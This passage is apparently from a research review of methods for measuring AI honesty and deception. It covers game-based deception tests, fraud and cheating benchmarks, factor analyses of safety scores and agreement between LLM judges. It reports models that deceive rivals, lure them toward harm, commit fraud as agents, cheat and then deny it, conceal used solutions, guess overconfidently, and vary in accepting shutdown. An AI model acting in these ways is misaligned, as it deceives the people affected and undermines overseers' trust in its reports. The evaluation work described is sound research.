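| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 82 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 31 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 51 | 39 | 8 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78 | 33 | 45 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59 | 35 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 6 | 43 | 10 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 92 |

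The differences between models are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of 6% has a 95% interval of 2% to 17%, while the intervals for the three models at 100% start at 93%. Which company developed a model explains little of the variation, since OpenAI's three models span almost the whole range. Greater capability did not bring greater honesty either. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the most capable models in their families, and neither was less deceptive than the smaller ones.

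The ranking depends on whether silence counts as deception. If only active deception counts, Grok 4.6 drops from joint first to sixth and GPT-5.6 Luna ties with GPT-5.6 Terra. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.72, even though both come from the same games.

MASK counts only false statements as lies, so it would miss most of this behaviour. Casey and colleagues classed only one of the 392 runs as misleading, though some of the 27 mixed runs may also contain false statements. The misleading run came from GPT-5.6 Terra, the most honest of the eight models on the full definition. MASK and Four Bridges could therefore rank these models very differently, even if each test correctly applied its own definition.

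The study reports no MASK scores for the eight models, but other results allow a few comparisons. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 5 did better on MASK than Claude Mythos 5.1, yet it deceived in every run of Four Bridges. In Xu and colleagues' coding and tool-use tasks that gave models an inducement to deceive, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 deceived at nearly equal rates, but their rates in Four Bridges were 41 points apart. These comparisons involve too few models to estimate a correlation, but they show that how a model compares with a close relative can change from one test to another.

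### When the players know that someone is informed

In a second version of the game, Casey and colleagues told all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying which one. The deception rate fell from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, and from 78% to almost zero for GLM-5.2. It stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6.

The models' ranking changed along with their deception rates. In the original game, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived far more often than Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna. In the new version, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both named the death room in every run, the most honest result possible. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore moved from near the bottom of the honesty ranking to a tie for the top.

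Casey and colleagues suggest that the other players pressed the informed agent to identify itself, so it had to either admit what it knew or deny it. Admissions and denials both became more common. The number of misleading runs rose from one to 42, and in 39 of these the agent denied having the information. Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of the 42. This version of the game is more like a question-and-answer test, because somebody asks and the model has to answer truthfully or lie. If MASK agrees with either version, it is more likely to agree with this one.

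Higher stakes made much less difference. When the researchers told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 100% to 76%, but every other model stayed within ten points of its original rate.

The game runs in real time, so speed may also have affected the scores. A slow model has fewer chances to warn anyone, and silence counts as deception. GPT-5.6 Terra took a median of 2.4 seconds per turn and used 13 turns in a run, while Grok 4.6 took 8.7 seconds and used four. Casey and colleagues found that speed was only loosely related to which rooms players ended up in, but it could still have affected how often models stayed silent. Slowness can't fully explain Grok 4.6's score, because the model often denied what it knew when asked.

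### Whether withholding is fair play

One objection to Four Bridges is that keeping a secret in a competitive game is not dishonest. The instructions tell each agent to maximise its score, and they describe the informed agent's knowledge as private, so some models may have thought they had to keep it secret. In notes that the other players could not see, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that revealing its knowledge might be "risky/against rules". A model that keeps the secret in the game might still openly share the same information with a user who asked for it.

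Casey and colleagues reply that a deceptive act is no less deceptive for being rational, but they accept that a model may give less weight to consequences in a game than it would in deployment.

The objection is strongest for the 122 runs, out of 285 deceptive ones, in which the agent only withheld information. Even there it does not apply to every run, because some of those agents endorsed a plan that sent another player to the death room. It is weaker for the 159 runs in which the agent lured someone. In one of these, Claude Opus 5 proposed a room for every player and gave itself a safe one. It wrote in its notes that whoever took the fourth room would die, but that this was "not my problem".

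The comparison with poker also fits the original game badly. Poker players know that their opponents hold hidden cards, and they agree to play on those terms. In the original Four Bridges, the uninformed players don't know that anyone has more information than they do. The second version, in which they know that someone has a secret, is closer to poker. If models withheld information because they saw it as fair play, they should have deceived at least as much in that version, but six of the eight deceived less. However, pressure from the other players may explain some of this drop, since a model can't easily stay silent when someone asks it a direct question.

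Four Bridges is therefore reasonable evidence of how models treat others who don't know they are at a disadvantage, but weaker evidence of how honest the models are with their users, who are not their rivals.

### Outcomes that depend on the other agents

Scoring Four Bridges by the harm to the other players would produce yet another result. At least one uninformed player entered the death room in 94% of all runs, and in 81% of the runs in which the informed agent had named that room. Many players did not believe an honest warning. Those who expressed doubt about one entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who expressed none. A score based on harm would therefore depend on the listeners' trust as well as the informed agent's honesty.

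*CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation by researchers at Sakana AI and KPMG, has the same difficulty. Six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that inflated its revenue or net income. Such trades need a partner, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. An evaluator who counted only completed trades would find GPT-6 Astra more honest when its rival was Claude Sonnet 5.5, even though GPT-6 Astra was just as willing to make them. These two models earned by far the most in the simulation, so business ability probably does not explain the difference in their conduct.

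Other agents can also affect whether a model cheats. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams in which one member was honest, deviant or silent. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 45.0% of cases with an honest peer, 78.3% with a silent one and 98.3% with a deviant one. Kimi K3's rate varied much less, between 73.3% and 83.3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore cheated less than Kimi K3 when the peer was honest, but more when the peer was deviant.

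Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in that experiment, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. None of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the peer's message, so its results do not show whether a message would have influenced it. GPT-5.6 Sol is the only one of the experiment's seven models that Casey and colleagues also tested. It deceived in 90% of runs of the original Four Bridges and in none when the players knew that someone was informed, so its 100% cheating rate is consistent with its behavior in the original game but not in the other version.

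### The same cases as advice, drafts and actions

Four Bridges and MASK differ in situation, audience and stakes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the test method. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) comes closer to doing so. It has 159 scenarios based on US court cases and validated by legal experts. Each gives a model an opportunity to misstate or conceal an important fact, without explicitly instructing it to. In one, the model can describe product tests as independent although the company paid for them. In another, it can hide an unfavourable regulatory investigation from clients.

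Every model faces each scenario in three tasks: advising a user, drafting a message for the user to send, and acting directly on the user's behalf. Averaged over 20 models and without added pressure, the fraud rate was 3.0% for advising, 14.7% for drafting and 21.4% for acting. The facts of the cases did not change, so switching the task from advising to acting was enough to raise the rate about sevenfold. Testing models only as advisers would badly underestimate how often they commit fraud as agents.

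These averages do not show whether the models kept the same order. All the models' rates could have risen in proportion, or a few models with very high rates could account for most of the increase. Overall fraud rates ranged from near zero to more than 40% across models, a spread wide enough to allow either explanation.

Advising rates would be a poor basis for ranking the models in any case. If the 20 models count equally towards the average of 3.0%, at most six can have a rate of 10% or more. The rest must have similar rates, so a handful of responses can change their order. That would weaken the correlation between advising and acting even if the same disposition affected both. A researcher could check this with each model's rates by treating the three tasks as three methods in Campbell and Fiske's design. With 20 independent models, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to differ significantly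 from zero at the 5% level.

The tasks may also measure somewhat different constructs. A model that advises a user to hide an investigation from clients is honest with the user but helps deceive the clients. A model that hides the investigation in its own message to the clients deceives them directly. Kolt scores both as fraud, which makes sense for a legal benchmark, but only the second is dishonest in the narrow sense.

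Kolt also found that models concealed facts more often than they misrepresented them. This could partly explain the higher rate when models act, because an agent busy with a task can conceal something just by not mentioning it, whereas an adviser may have to address it directly. MASK would miss much of this concealment.

Models sometimes committed fraud after recognising the legal risk, so lack of legal knowledge can't fully explain it. Instructions substantially changed the fraud rate. Prompts to obey the law lowered it, and prompts to maximise profits or act agentically raised it. A model's tendency to follow such prompts could also affect its MASK score. If FraudBench and MASK ranked models similarly, obedience would be one of the first rival explanations to rule out.

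Agent tasks need a way to distinguish dishonesty from other reasons for the same behaviour. The benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this with control cases. Its agents deal with customers over matters such as refunds, deposits and insurance claims, where the company's interests may conflict with the customer's. Under a written law or company policy, the customer is entitled to the remedy in 64 of the 112 cases, and the agent should refuse it in the other 48. A model that refused every customer would make false denials in the first group and correct refusals in the second. This pattern would suggest that it was refusing by habit rather than recognising valid claims and lying about them.

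### Cheating and guessing

Agent tasks and factual questions can give opposite impressions of the same model. In a cheating test by the AI security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of all the models, 0.8%. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But in a November 2026 test of factual questions by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

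Claude Opus 5.5 shows a similar contrast. It never cheated in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, but it guessed on 50% of the questions it could not answer correctly in Artificial Analysis's test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon guessed much less often, at 11% and 4%. An older Google model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, cheated in at least 98% of cases in the peer experiment.

These results are not enough to tell whether models that cheat less guess more. Only GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have both scores here, and both have low cheating rates. Estimating a correlation would require guessing rates for models that cheat often, and cheating rates for Gemini 4. The two cheating rates also come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

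Neither score is a pure measure of honesty. Artificial Analysis's guessing rate is

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

Under the narrow definition, a guess is dishonest only if the model presents something it does not believe as known. A model that overestimates its knowledge will guess often, but in good faith. Its fault is poor self-knowledge, which counts as dishonesty only under broader definitions such as BeHonest's.

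The guessing rate also doesn't measure how much the model knows. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets six wrong and declines four, for a guessing rate of 60%. Another answers 50 correctly, gets ten wrong and declines 40, for a guessing rate of 20%. The second model is better at recognising what it doesn't know, but it gives more false answers.

Cheating primarily means breaking the rules of a task. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut and tells the user has cheated without deceiving anyone. Another might avoid cheating because it recognises the test, or because training has penalised that particular shortcut. Developers could reduce cheating by penalising shortcuts while still rewarding attempts at difficult questions, and scores on cheating tests and question-and-answer tests would then move in opposite directions. Neither change need affect whether the models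 say what they believe, so this would not mean that they had become more honest in one respect and less in another.

### What models say after cheating

Asking a model about its conduct afterwards comes closer to measuring honesty than counting how often it cheats, because a count would treat a model that admitted cheating and one that denied it as equally dishonest. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

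A follow-up question of this kind makes an agent task similar to MASK. The evaluator compares the model's later answer with the record of what it did, rather than with its answers to neutral belief questions. Unlike some of MASK's pressure prompts, the follow-up question contains no request for a false account, so a false answer can't be explained as the model completing a writing assignment.

A denial is a lie only if the model believes it cheated. The model may regard the shortcut as legitimate, or it may no longer have access to its earlier actions if the task was long. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by asking about a specific action, such as whether the model opened a file containing the answers, and by checking that the action is still in its context. They can also record whether the model volunteers the information unprompted. Claude Mythos 5.1 did not tell users that it had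 used leaked solutions, but a model that omits such a fact might still admit it when questioned. With both measurements, a researcher could test whether MASK predicts denials under questioning better than it predicts omissions.

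## Factor analyses of many safety and honesty measures at once

Comparing many tests two at a time is unwieldy, since 37 measures make 666 pairs. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying variables that could produce all the correlations. In 2026, two teams applied it to language models' safety scores. One found a single general factor that included honesty, while the other found at least two factors, with truthfulness almost unrelated to how strictly models refuse requests.

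### How factor analysis works

Suppose a researcher gives many models eight tests, four of honesty and four of refusal. Any two tests of the same kind correlate 0.7, and any honesty test correlates 0.4 with any refusal test. In an exploratory factor analysis, the researcher doesn't specify in advance which factor affects which test, as the trait and method models described earlier require. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation:

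x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is its level on each factor, and e is the error specific to each test. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each test. With a single factor and standardised scores, a loading is the correlation between test and factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. As before, the correlation between two tests that share only one factor should equal the product of their loadings on that factor.

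Principal component analysis is similar to factor analysis but has no error term. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Dividing a component's eigenvalue by the number of tests gives its share of the variance. In the example, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.7, or 59% of the variance. All eight tests load 0.77 on this component, so it looks like a general factor. The second eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.4 = 1.5, or 19%, and its component separates the honesty tests from the refusal tests.

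The researcher can also rotate a factor solution, which means describing the same correlations with different factors. After rotation, the four honesty tests load 0.84 on one factor, the four refusal tests load 0.84 on another, and the two factors correlate 0.57. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so honesty could still be a distinct trait even though the first component explains 59% of the variance. Every test loads positively on the first component whenever all the correlations are positive, so the positive loadings are uninformative too.

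Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They simulate many data sets of the same size in which the scores are unrelated, and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the simulated eigenvalues at the same rank. They also check how well a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. Two common indices of this fit are RMSEA, where values below 0.06 mean a close fit, and CFI, where values above 0.95 mean a good fit.

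Researchers first applied factor analysis to capability tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reported three factors in 29 models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) each found one dominant factor, which explained about 66% and 75% of the variance, respectively.

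### A general factor in 37 behaviours

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories, and 217 of them concern honesty. In one, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user replies that WeWork and Uber lost money too, and later claims that a partner from a well-known start-up programme approved the numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5 against a list of good and bad behaviours for that scenario.

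Petrova and Burden then ran a principal component analysis on each model's average score for each behaviour. The 37 behaviours had a mean correlation of 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. Parallel analysis supported keeping only the first, which they call a general alignment factor. These are its loadings on the behaviours in the honesty category, where a high score always means the desirable behaviour:

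| Behaviour | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Deception (refusing to deceive) | 0.955 | 91% |
| Sycophancy (resisting it) | 0.885 | 78% |
| Honesty (giving truthful information) | 0.873 | 76% |
| Deception resistance (truthfulness under pressure) | 0.814 | 66% |
| Consistency | 0.710 | 50% |
| Lying by omission (avoiding it) | 0.689 | 47% |
| Evaluation awareness (behaving well when aware of a test) | 0.365 | 13% |
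| Sandbagging (not underperforming on purpose) | 0.232 | 5% |

The last two loadings are low partly because nearly all the models did well, averaging about 4.8 out of 5, so there was little variation to explain. This reason applies less to lying by omission. The general factor doesn't account for about half of the variance in that measure, though some of that half must be noise.

The honesty behaviours correlate strongly with one another, but they are not distinct from the other behaviours. Protecting personal information loads 0.927 on the general factor, higher than honesty does. The highest of the 666 correlations (0.936) is between deception and "boundary erosion". In one boundary erosion scenario, a user's questions drift from password tips to ways of getting into someone else's account. Deception also correlates 0.932 with strategic deception, which Petrova and Burden place in another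 category. The two behaviours' loadings on the general factor already predict a correlation of 0.955 × 0.963, or 0.92, so a separate deception factor would explain almost nothing more.

Self-preservation was the one exception, with a loading of −0.113. A model scores 5 for supporting a kill switch and 1 for arguing against it, so the negative loading means that models that behaved better elsewhere accepted shutdown slightly less readily. Petrova and Burden conclude the opposite, that models with better general alignment show less self-preserving behaviour. But with 24 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to differ reliably from zero, and even the strongest negative correlation with self-preservation was only −0.26. The safest reading is that acceptance of shutdown was unrelated to the other behaviours in this sample.

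### One judge for every score

If the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, is biased towards the manner of certain models, it may raise their scores on all 37 behaviours and so create a general factor. To check the judge, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations, 30 of which were borderline. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the people's average ratings and were within one point of them for 84% of the conversations.

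This is good evidence that the judge's scores are not arbitrary and that people would rank the conversations in much the same order, but weak evidence that the judge can distinguish honesty from other virtues. The fifty conversations are spread over 37 behaviours, so there are only one or two per behaviour. A judge that scored each conversation only on a general impression could still reach 0.84 if the people did the same.

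The raters and the judge also marked which of the listed behaviours they had seen. Petrova and Burden measured agreement on these with F1, which is 1 when two sets of choices match perfectly and 0 when they have nothing in common. F1 was 0.69 for the good behaviours and only 0.11 for the bad ones. The raters and the judge usually agreed that a conversation had gone badly, but seldom on what had gone wrong. This matters for a factor analysis because the reason for a low score determines whether it counts as a failure of honesty or of something else, such as caution.

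Averaging makes the problem worse. Each behaviour has about 24 scenarios, so random errors in the judge's scores mostly cancel out in a model's average, but a consistent preference for that model's style does not. A judge can also agree with human labels without assessing the quality in question. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), scoring rules that ignored that quality reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much of a judge's overall verdict its stated criteria explain. This would be a useful follow-up to the F1 of 0.11.

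Two suspicions about the judge are easier to dismiss. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges mark essays. Their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but two judges could differ in severity by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Severity does not affect correlations if the judge is equally harsh to every model. Sunkavalli also found a halo effect, in which a judge's marks for different qualities shared a common impression when it gave them all in one reply. Asking for each mark separately halved the effect, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that it was worse than in trained human raters. This effect could not arise in the alignment study, because each conversation received one score for one behaviour.

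Favouritism towards Claude models doesn't explain the factor either. On about 450 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than the others, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored them 0.39 and 0.35 points higher. GPT-5.2's and Gemini's scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72. This check can't detect a bias that all three judges share, and the factor analysis used only Claude's scores.

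Many of the scenarios also share an origin, since software generated them from descriptions of the behaviours. All are scored on the same scale, where a perfect 5 requires a reply that is "appropriate and helpful". In another sycophancy scenario, a user with depression asks the model to endorse a plan to quit a stable job and trade shares. The model earns credit for questioning the plan but also for expressing care, so a blunt model could lose marks despite being entirely honest. General skill at delicate conversations would therefore raise scores in every category.

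### Sample size, capability and developers

Petrova and Burden had fewer models than behaviours, so they could not run the standard checks of sample adequacy, and they call for replication. But chance is very unlikely to explain the general factor. Its eigenvalue was 22.28, whereas in simulated data of the same size with unrelated scores, the first eigenvalue exceeded 5.34 (about 14% of the variance) only 5% of the time.

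The small sample matters much more for the claim that there is only one factor. To pass the same threshold, a second component would have had to explain 14% of the variance, more than a third of what the first left unexplained. An honesty factor explaining 10% would have gone undetected.

Petrova and Burden also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 as evidence that the behaviours measure one construct. Alpha reflects internal consistency, but it rises with the number of measures and is a poor indicator of how many factors there are. If the 37 behaviours formed two uncorrelated groups of 18 and 19, with correlations of 0.6 within each group, alpha would still be 0.94.

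Capability is an obvious candidate for a common cause. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, general alignment correlated 0.72 with capability. Capability would then account for 52% of the variance in the general factor (95% interval about 16% to 78%). If capability affects the measures only through that factor, controlling for capability lowers the predicted correlation between honesty and lying by omission from 0.60 to 0.43. A weaker general factor would remain, but some of it could still reflect capability that the index measures badly. Similarly, in Kearns's analysis of 19 reasoning tasks and 4,395 models, controlling for the number of parameters reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

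The same figures imply that the honesty score correlates about 0.63 with capability. MASK scores, as described earlier, have shown no such consistent relation with capability, so the honesty scenarios and MASK probably measure rather different things.

The developer may be an even more important cause. About 85% of the variance in the models' published overall scores is between developers, or roughly 75% after correcting for the small groups. All three Anthropic models are in the top four, and the three Mistral models rank last. A company that trains its models carefully to be honest probably also trains them to protect privacy and resist manipulation. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across objectives could explain their result. Subtracting each developer's average before the analysis would test this, although with only 24 models, little variation would remain.

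The factor could help a buyer predict how a new model from a familiar developer will behave. It gives much less support to Petrova and Burden's suggestion that training on one property may improve the others, because behaviours can be correlated across models without having a common cause inside any of them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that, inside a model, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise depend on separable representations and can change independently.

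### Several factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took existing benchmarks instead of writing new scenarios. They began with an item response model. The version described earlier gives each question a difficulty, and theirs adds a second parameter:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_m − b_j))),

where θ_m and b_j are again the model's trait level and the question's difficulty, and P is the probability of the response that the benchmark rewards. The new parameter, a_j, is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models above its difficulty from models below it. For a model one unit above the difficulty, P is 0.88 if a_j is 2 but only 0.62 if a_j is 0.5. Within every benchmark, the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold, so counting all questions equally would have wasted information.

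Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the statistical model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight trait levels. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete data, allowing the factors to correlate.

One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, which is below the usual standard. Three factors explained 77% and raised the CFI to 0.97. One form of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two. The researchers also analysed all 5,055 usable questions directly, and one criterion favoured two factors. In that analysis, adding a second factor greatly improved predictions for held-out models, while a third helped less and a fourth helped little. The researchers regard "at least two" factors as the robust conclusion and use three for description.

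| Benchmark | Rewarded response | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned LLM | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | LLM judge | refusal strictness (negative) |
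| TruthfulQA | true answers | text similarity | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | string matching | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | safe handling of health requests | string matching | contextual harm |

Refusal strictness is the best supported of the three factors. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), as expected if some models refuse more of everything. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm and 0.01 with truthfulness.

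The 0.01 is weak evidence that truthfulness is separate from the rest of safety, because the truthfulness factor depends on just two benchmarks, which correlate at about 0.52, and one of them tests refusal. TruthfulQA is the only test of truth among the eight benchmarks. Unlike MASK, none of the eight establishes what a model believes before checking what it says, so the analysis does not measure honesty in the narrow sense.

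The scoring of TruthfulQA adds further doubt, because the study used a program that compares the wording of each answer with reference answers. When the researchers collected answers from the same models again, the typical model's result changed on 25% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer. Random changes should largely average out over 817 questions, but a program that favours certain phrasings would distort the ranking however many questions there were. TruthfulQA and AHB also conflict, with a correlation of −0.56, even though the correlation between factors is near zero.

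The table also shows that the factors line up perfectly with the scoring methods, so the analysis can't separate the two. All four benchmarks on the first factor use an LLM to score replies, the two on the second use other automatic methods, and both on the third use string matching. An LLM judge that readily classifies replies as refusals would raise scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and lower them on OR-Bench-Hard, which is the observed pattern. Still, a real trade-off between caution and helpfulness is a more natural explanation for correlations that strong. The contextual harm factor rests on one correlation of 0.58 between two string-matched tests, so their shared scoring method is a serious alternative explanation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names summarise loadings and are not necessarily validated constructs.

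### How both results can hold

The studies' main results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the studies measured different things. A model scores well on the honesty scenarios by standing by a sound judgement under pressure, and on TruthfulQA by avoiding popular misconceptions. It could easily do well on one and badly on the other. Honesty under pressure may correlate with privacy and resistance to manipulation even if factual truthfulness is unrelated to refusal.

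The statistics are also closer than they look. The first component of the 37 behaviours explained 60% of the variance, and the single factor for the eight benchmarks explained 47%. As the invented example showed, a first component of that size can coexist with distinct factors. The studies differ in how much a second factor adds. For the eight benchmarks, it added 22 percentage points. The smaller study, of 37 behaviours, would probably have detected a second component that large, because its eigenvalue would have been about 8. It would have missed a component the size of the third factor, which added only 8 points.

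Each study's method also favoured the result it found. One used a single judge, a single scale and a common source of scenarios, which tends to strengthen the correlations between behaviours. The other used five kinds of scoring for eight benchmarks, which tends to weaken them.

The scale of the scores can also affect the result. Petrova and Burden analysed plain averages, whereas the trait levels in the other study come from a logistic curve, which stretches differences near the top and bottom. When Kearns analysed plain accuracies on the 19 reasoning tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. After a logistic transformation of the same data, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. Kearns says the dominant factor disappeared because the analysis included model size, but the transformed data gave nearly the same split without model size.

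A third data set contains both a large general factor and a partly separate deception component. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly elsewhere. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 data sets and measured how eight behaviours changed in each of the 104 resulting models. The first component explained 77.5% of the variance in these changes. The second explained 9.8% and consisted mainly of deception.

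Domingues and colleagues also checked how well a single misalignment rate, from eight open-ended questions, accounted for each behaviour. It explained 77% of the variance in hallucination, 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. For example, Gemma-4-31B's average change was 0.08 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, but its change for deception was 0.43.

These models became worse because researchers trained them on harmful or incorrect examples, so the figures don't show how released models differ. Deception rates were already 40% to 70% before this training. The measure divides each change by the largest increase still possible, so these high starting rates magnify changes in deception, which may partly explain why deception appears separate from the other measures. Still, a study that kept only the first component here would have discarded most of the variation specific to deception.

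### Measures that could decide the question

A decisive study would need at least three tests of honesty in the narrow sense, because a factor with only two tests depends on a single correlation. The three could be MASK, a game such as Four Bridges, and a test that compares agents' final reports with the record of what they did. The study would also need tests of factual accuracy, refusal, over-refusal and capability. Zhang and colleagues collected the right kind of data by running three honesty benchmarks on the same models, but 14 models are too few for a factor analysis.

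Each trait would have to be measured with more than one scoring method. If people or programs scored some honesty tests and some refusal tests, and an LLM judge scored others of each kind, a factor that reflected the scoring method rather than the trait would be easy to recognise.

The two accounts then imply different correlations. Suppose MASK loads 0.6 on the general factor and the game loads 0.7. If general alignment is all they have in common, they should correlate about 0.42. If they correlated 0.6 instead, and other pairs of honesty tests with different scoring methods also exceeded their expected correlations by a similar amount, that would be evidence of a separate honesty factor. If MASK correlated no more with the game than with refusal tests that load about as heavily on the general factor, the case for a distinct honesty trait would be weak. A factor that included the accuracy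 tests along with MASK would look more like knowledge than honesty.

Shorter tests could make it affordable to evaluate a large sample of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen according to the model's earlier answers, could estimate scores on several refusal benchmarks and cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Truthfulness was harder to measure with fewer questions. A fixed set of 25 recovered the models' order with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 for refusal strictness. Shortening MASK in this way would first require running the full version on a large group of models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it distinguishes between models.

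## Probes, automated judges and human raters applied to the same responses

Correlations and factor analyses use each model's average score. A more basic check is to apply two measures to the same response and see whether both classify it as a lie. If they often disagree, at least one of them often misclassifies responses.

The percentage of matching labels is a poor guide when lies are rare. If two judges each flag 5% of responses completely at random, they still agree on about 90% of them, because both leave most responses unflagged. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

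κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share to expect by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 0 for the two random judges and 1 for perfect agreement.

### Agreement among judges and people

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-Nano to label responses to three deception benchmarks, including MASK. This judge read the question and the tested model's reasoning and answer, and was told not to count honest mistakes or deceptive plans that the model considered but rejected. On 600 responses, it agreed with three other LLM judges 81.7%, 80.2% and 69.5% of the time. About half of the labels would have matched by chance, so the kappas are only 0.63, 0.60 and 0.39.

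The same judge agreed more closely with human annotators. Its F1 against their majority label was 0.916 for deceptive responses and 0.832 for the rest. Together, these scores imply that the labels matched on about 89% of responses, with a kappa of about 0.75.

People disagree with one another too, which limits how well any judge can match them. In *DECOR* (2026), two specialists in model deception independently labelled 600 responses to the DeceptionBench that covers areas of life such as education and the economy. They agreed almost perfectly in most areas, but in education they often differed over whether a reply was evasive or merely simplified the subject, as a teacher might. In *Lies We Can See*, human annotators marked 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour in 48 records of the Minecraft game, and the LLM judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

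| Labellers | Material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, *DECOR* | replies about the economy | 0.93 |
| Two people, *DECOR* | replies about education | 0.55 |
| Two people, *Lies We Can See* | behaviour in a game | 0.79 |
| Person and LLM judge, *Lies We Can See* | behaviour in a game | 0.71 |
| LLM judge and three others, Asad and colleagues | responses to deception benchmarks | 0.63, 0.60, 0.39 |

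Agreement also depends on the kind of lie. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with one human annotator. GPT-5, the best of them, agreed with the annotator on all ten examples of sycophancy and eight of ten factual lies from MASK, but on only six of ten examples from games. With samples this small, eight matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

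In the games category, each of the five LLM judges, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, agreed with the panel's majority at least 95% of the time, but that majority matched the human rater on only 60% of examples. The two figures seem to come from different samples, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that LLM judges can share a standard for lying that a person would reject, and a majority vote would not correct this.

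Hopkins and colleagues first labelled responses by simple rules, such as whether a model's answer changed after the user expressed an opinion. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels, using the correct answers, and changed about 25% of them. The share was 46% for "self-sycophancy", in which a model defends a message because it appears to be its own. Some of the original labels were wrong because models sometimes change their answers at random, and the rules counted every change toward the user's opinion as a lie.

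### One proposition or the whole reply

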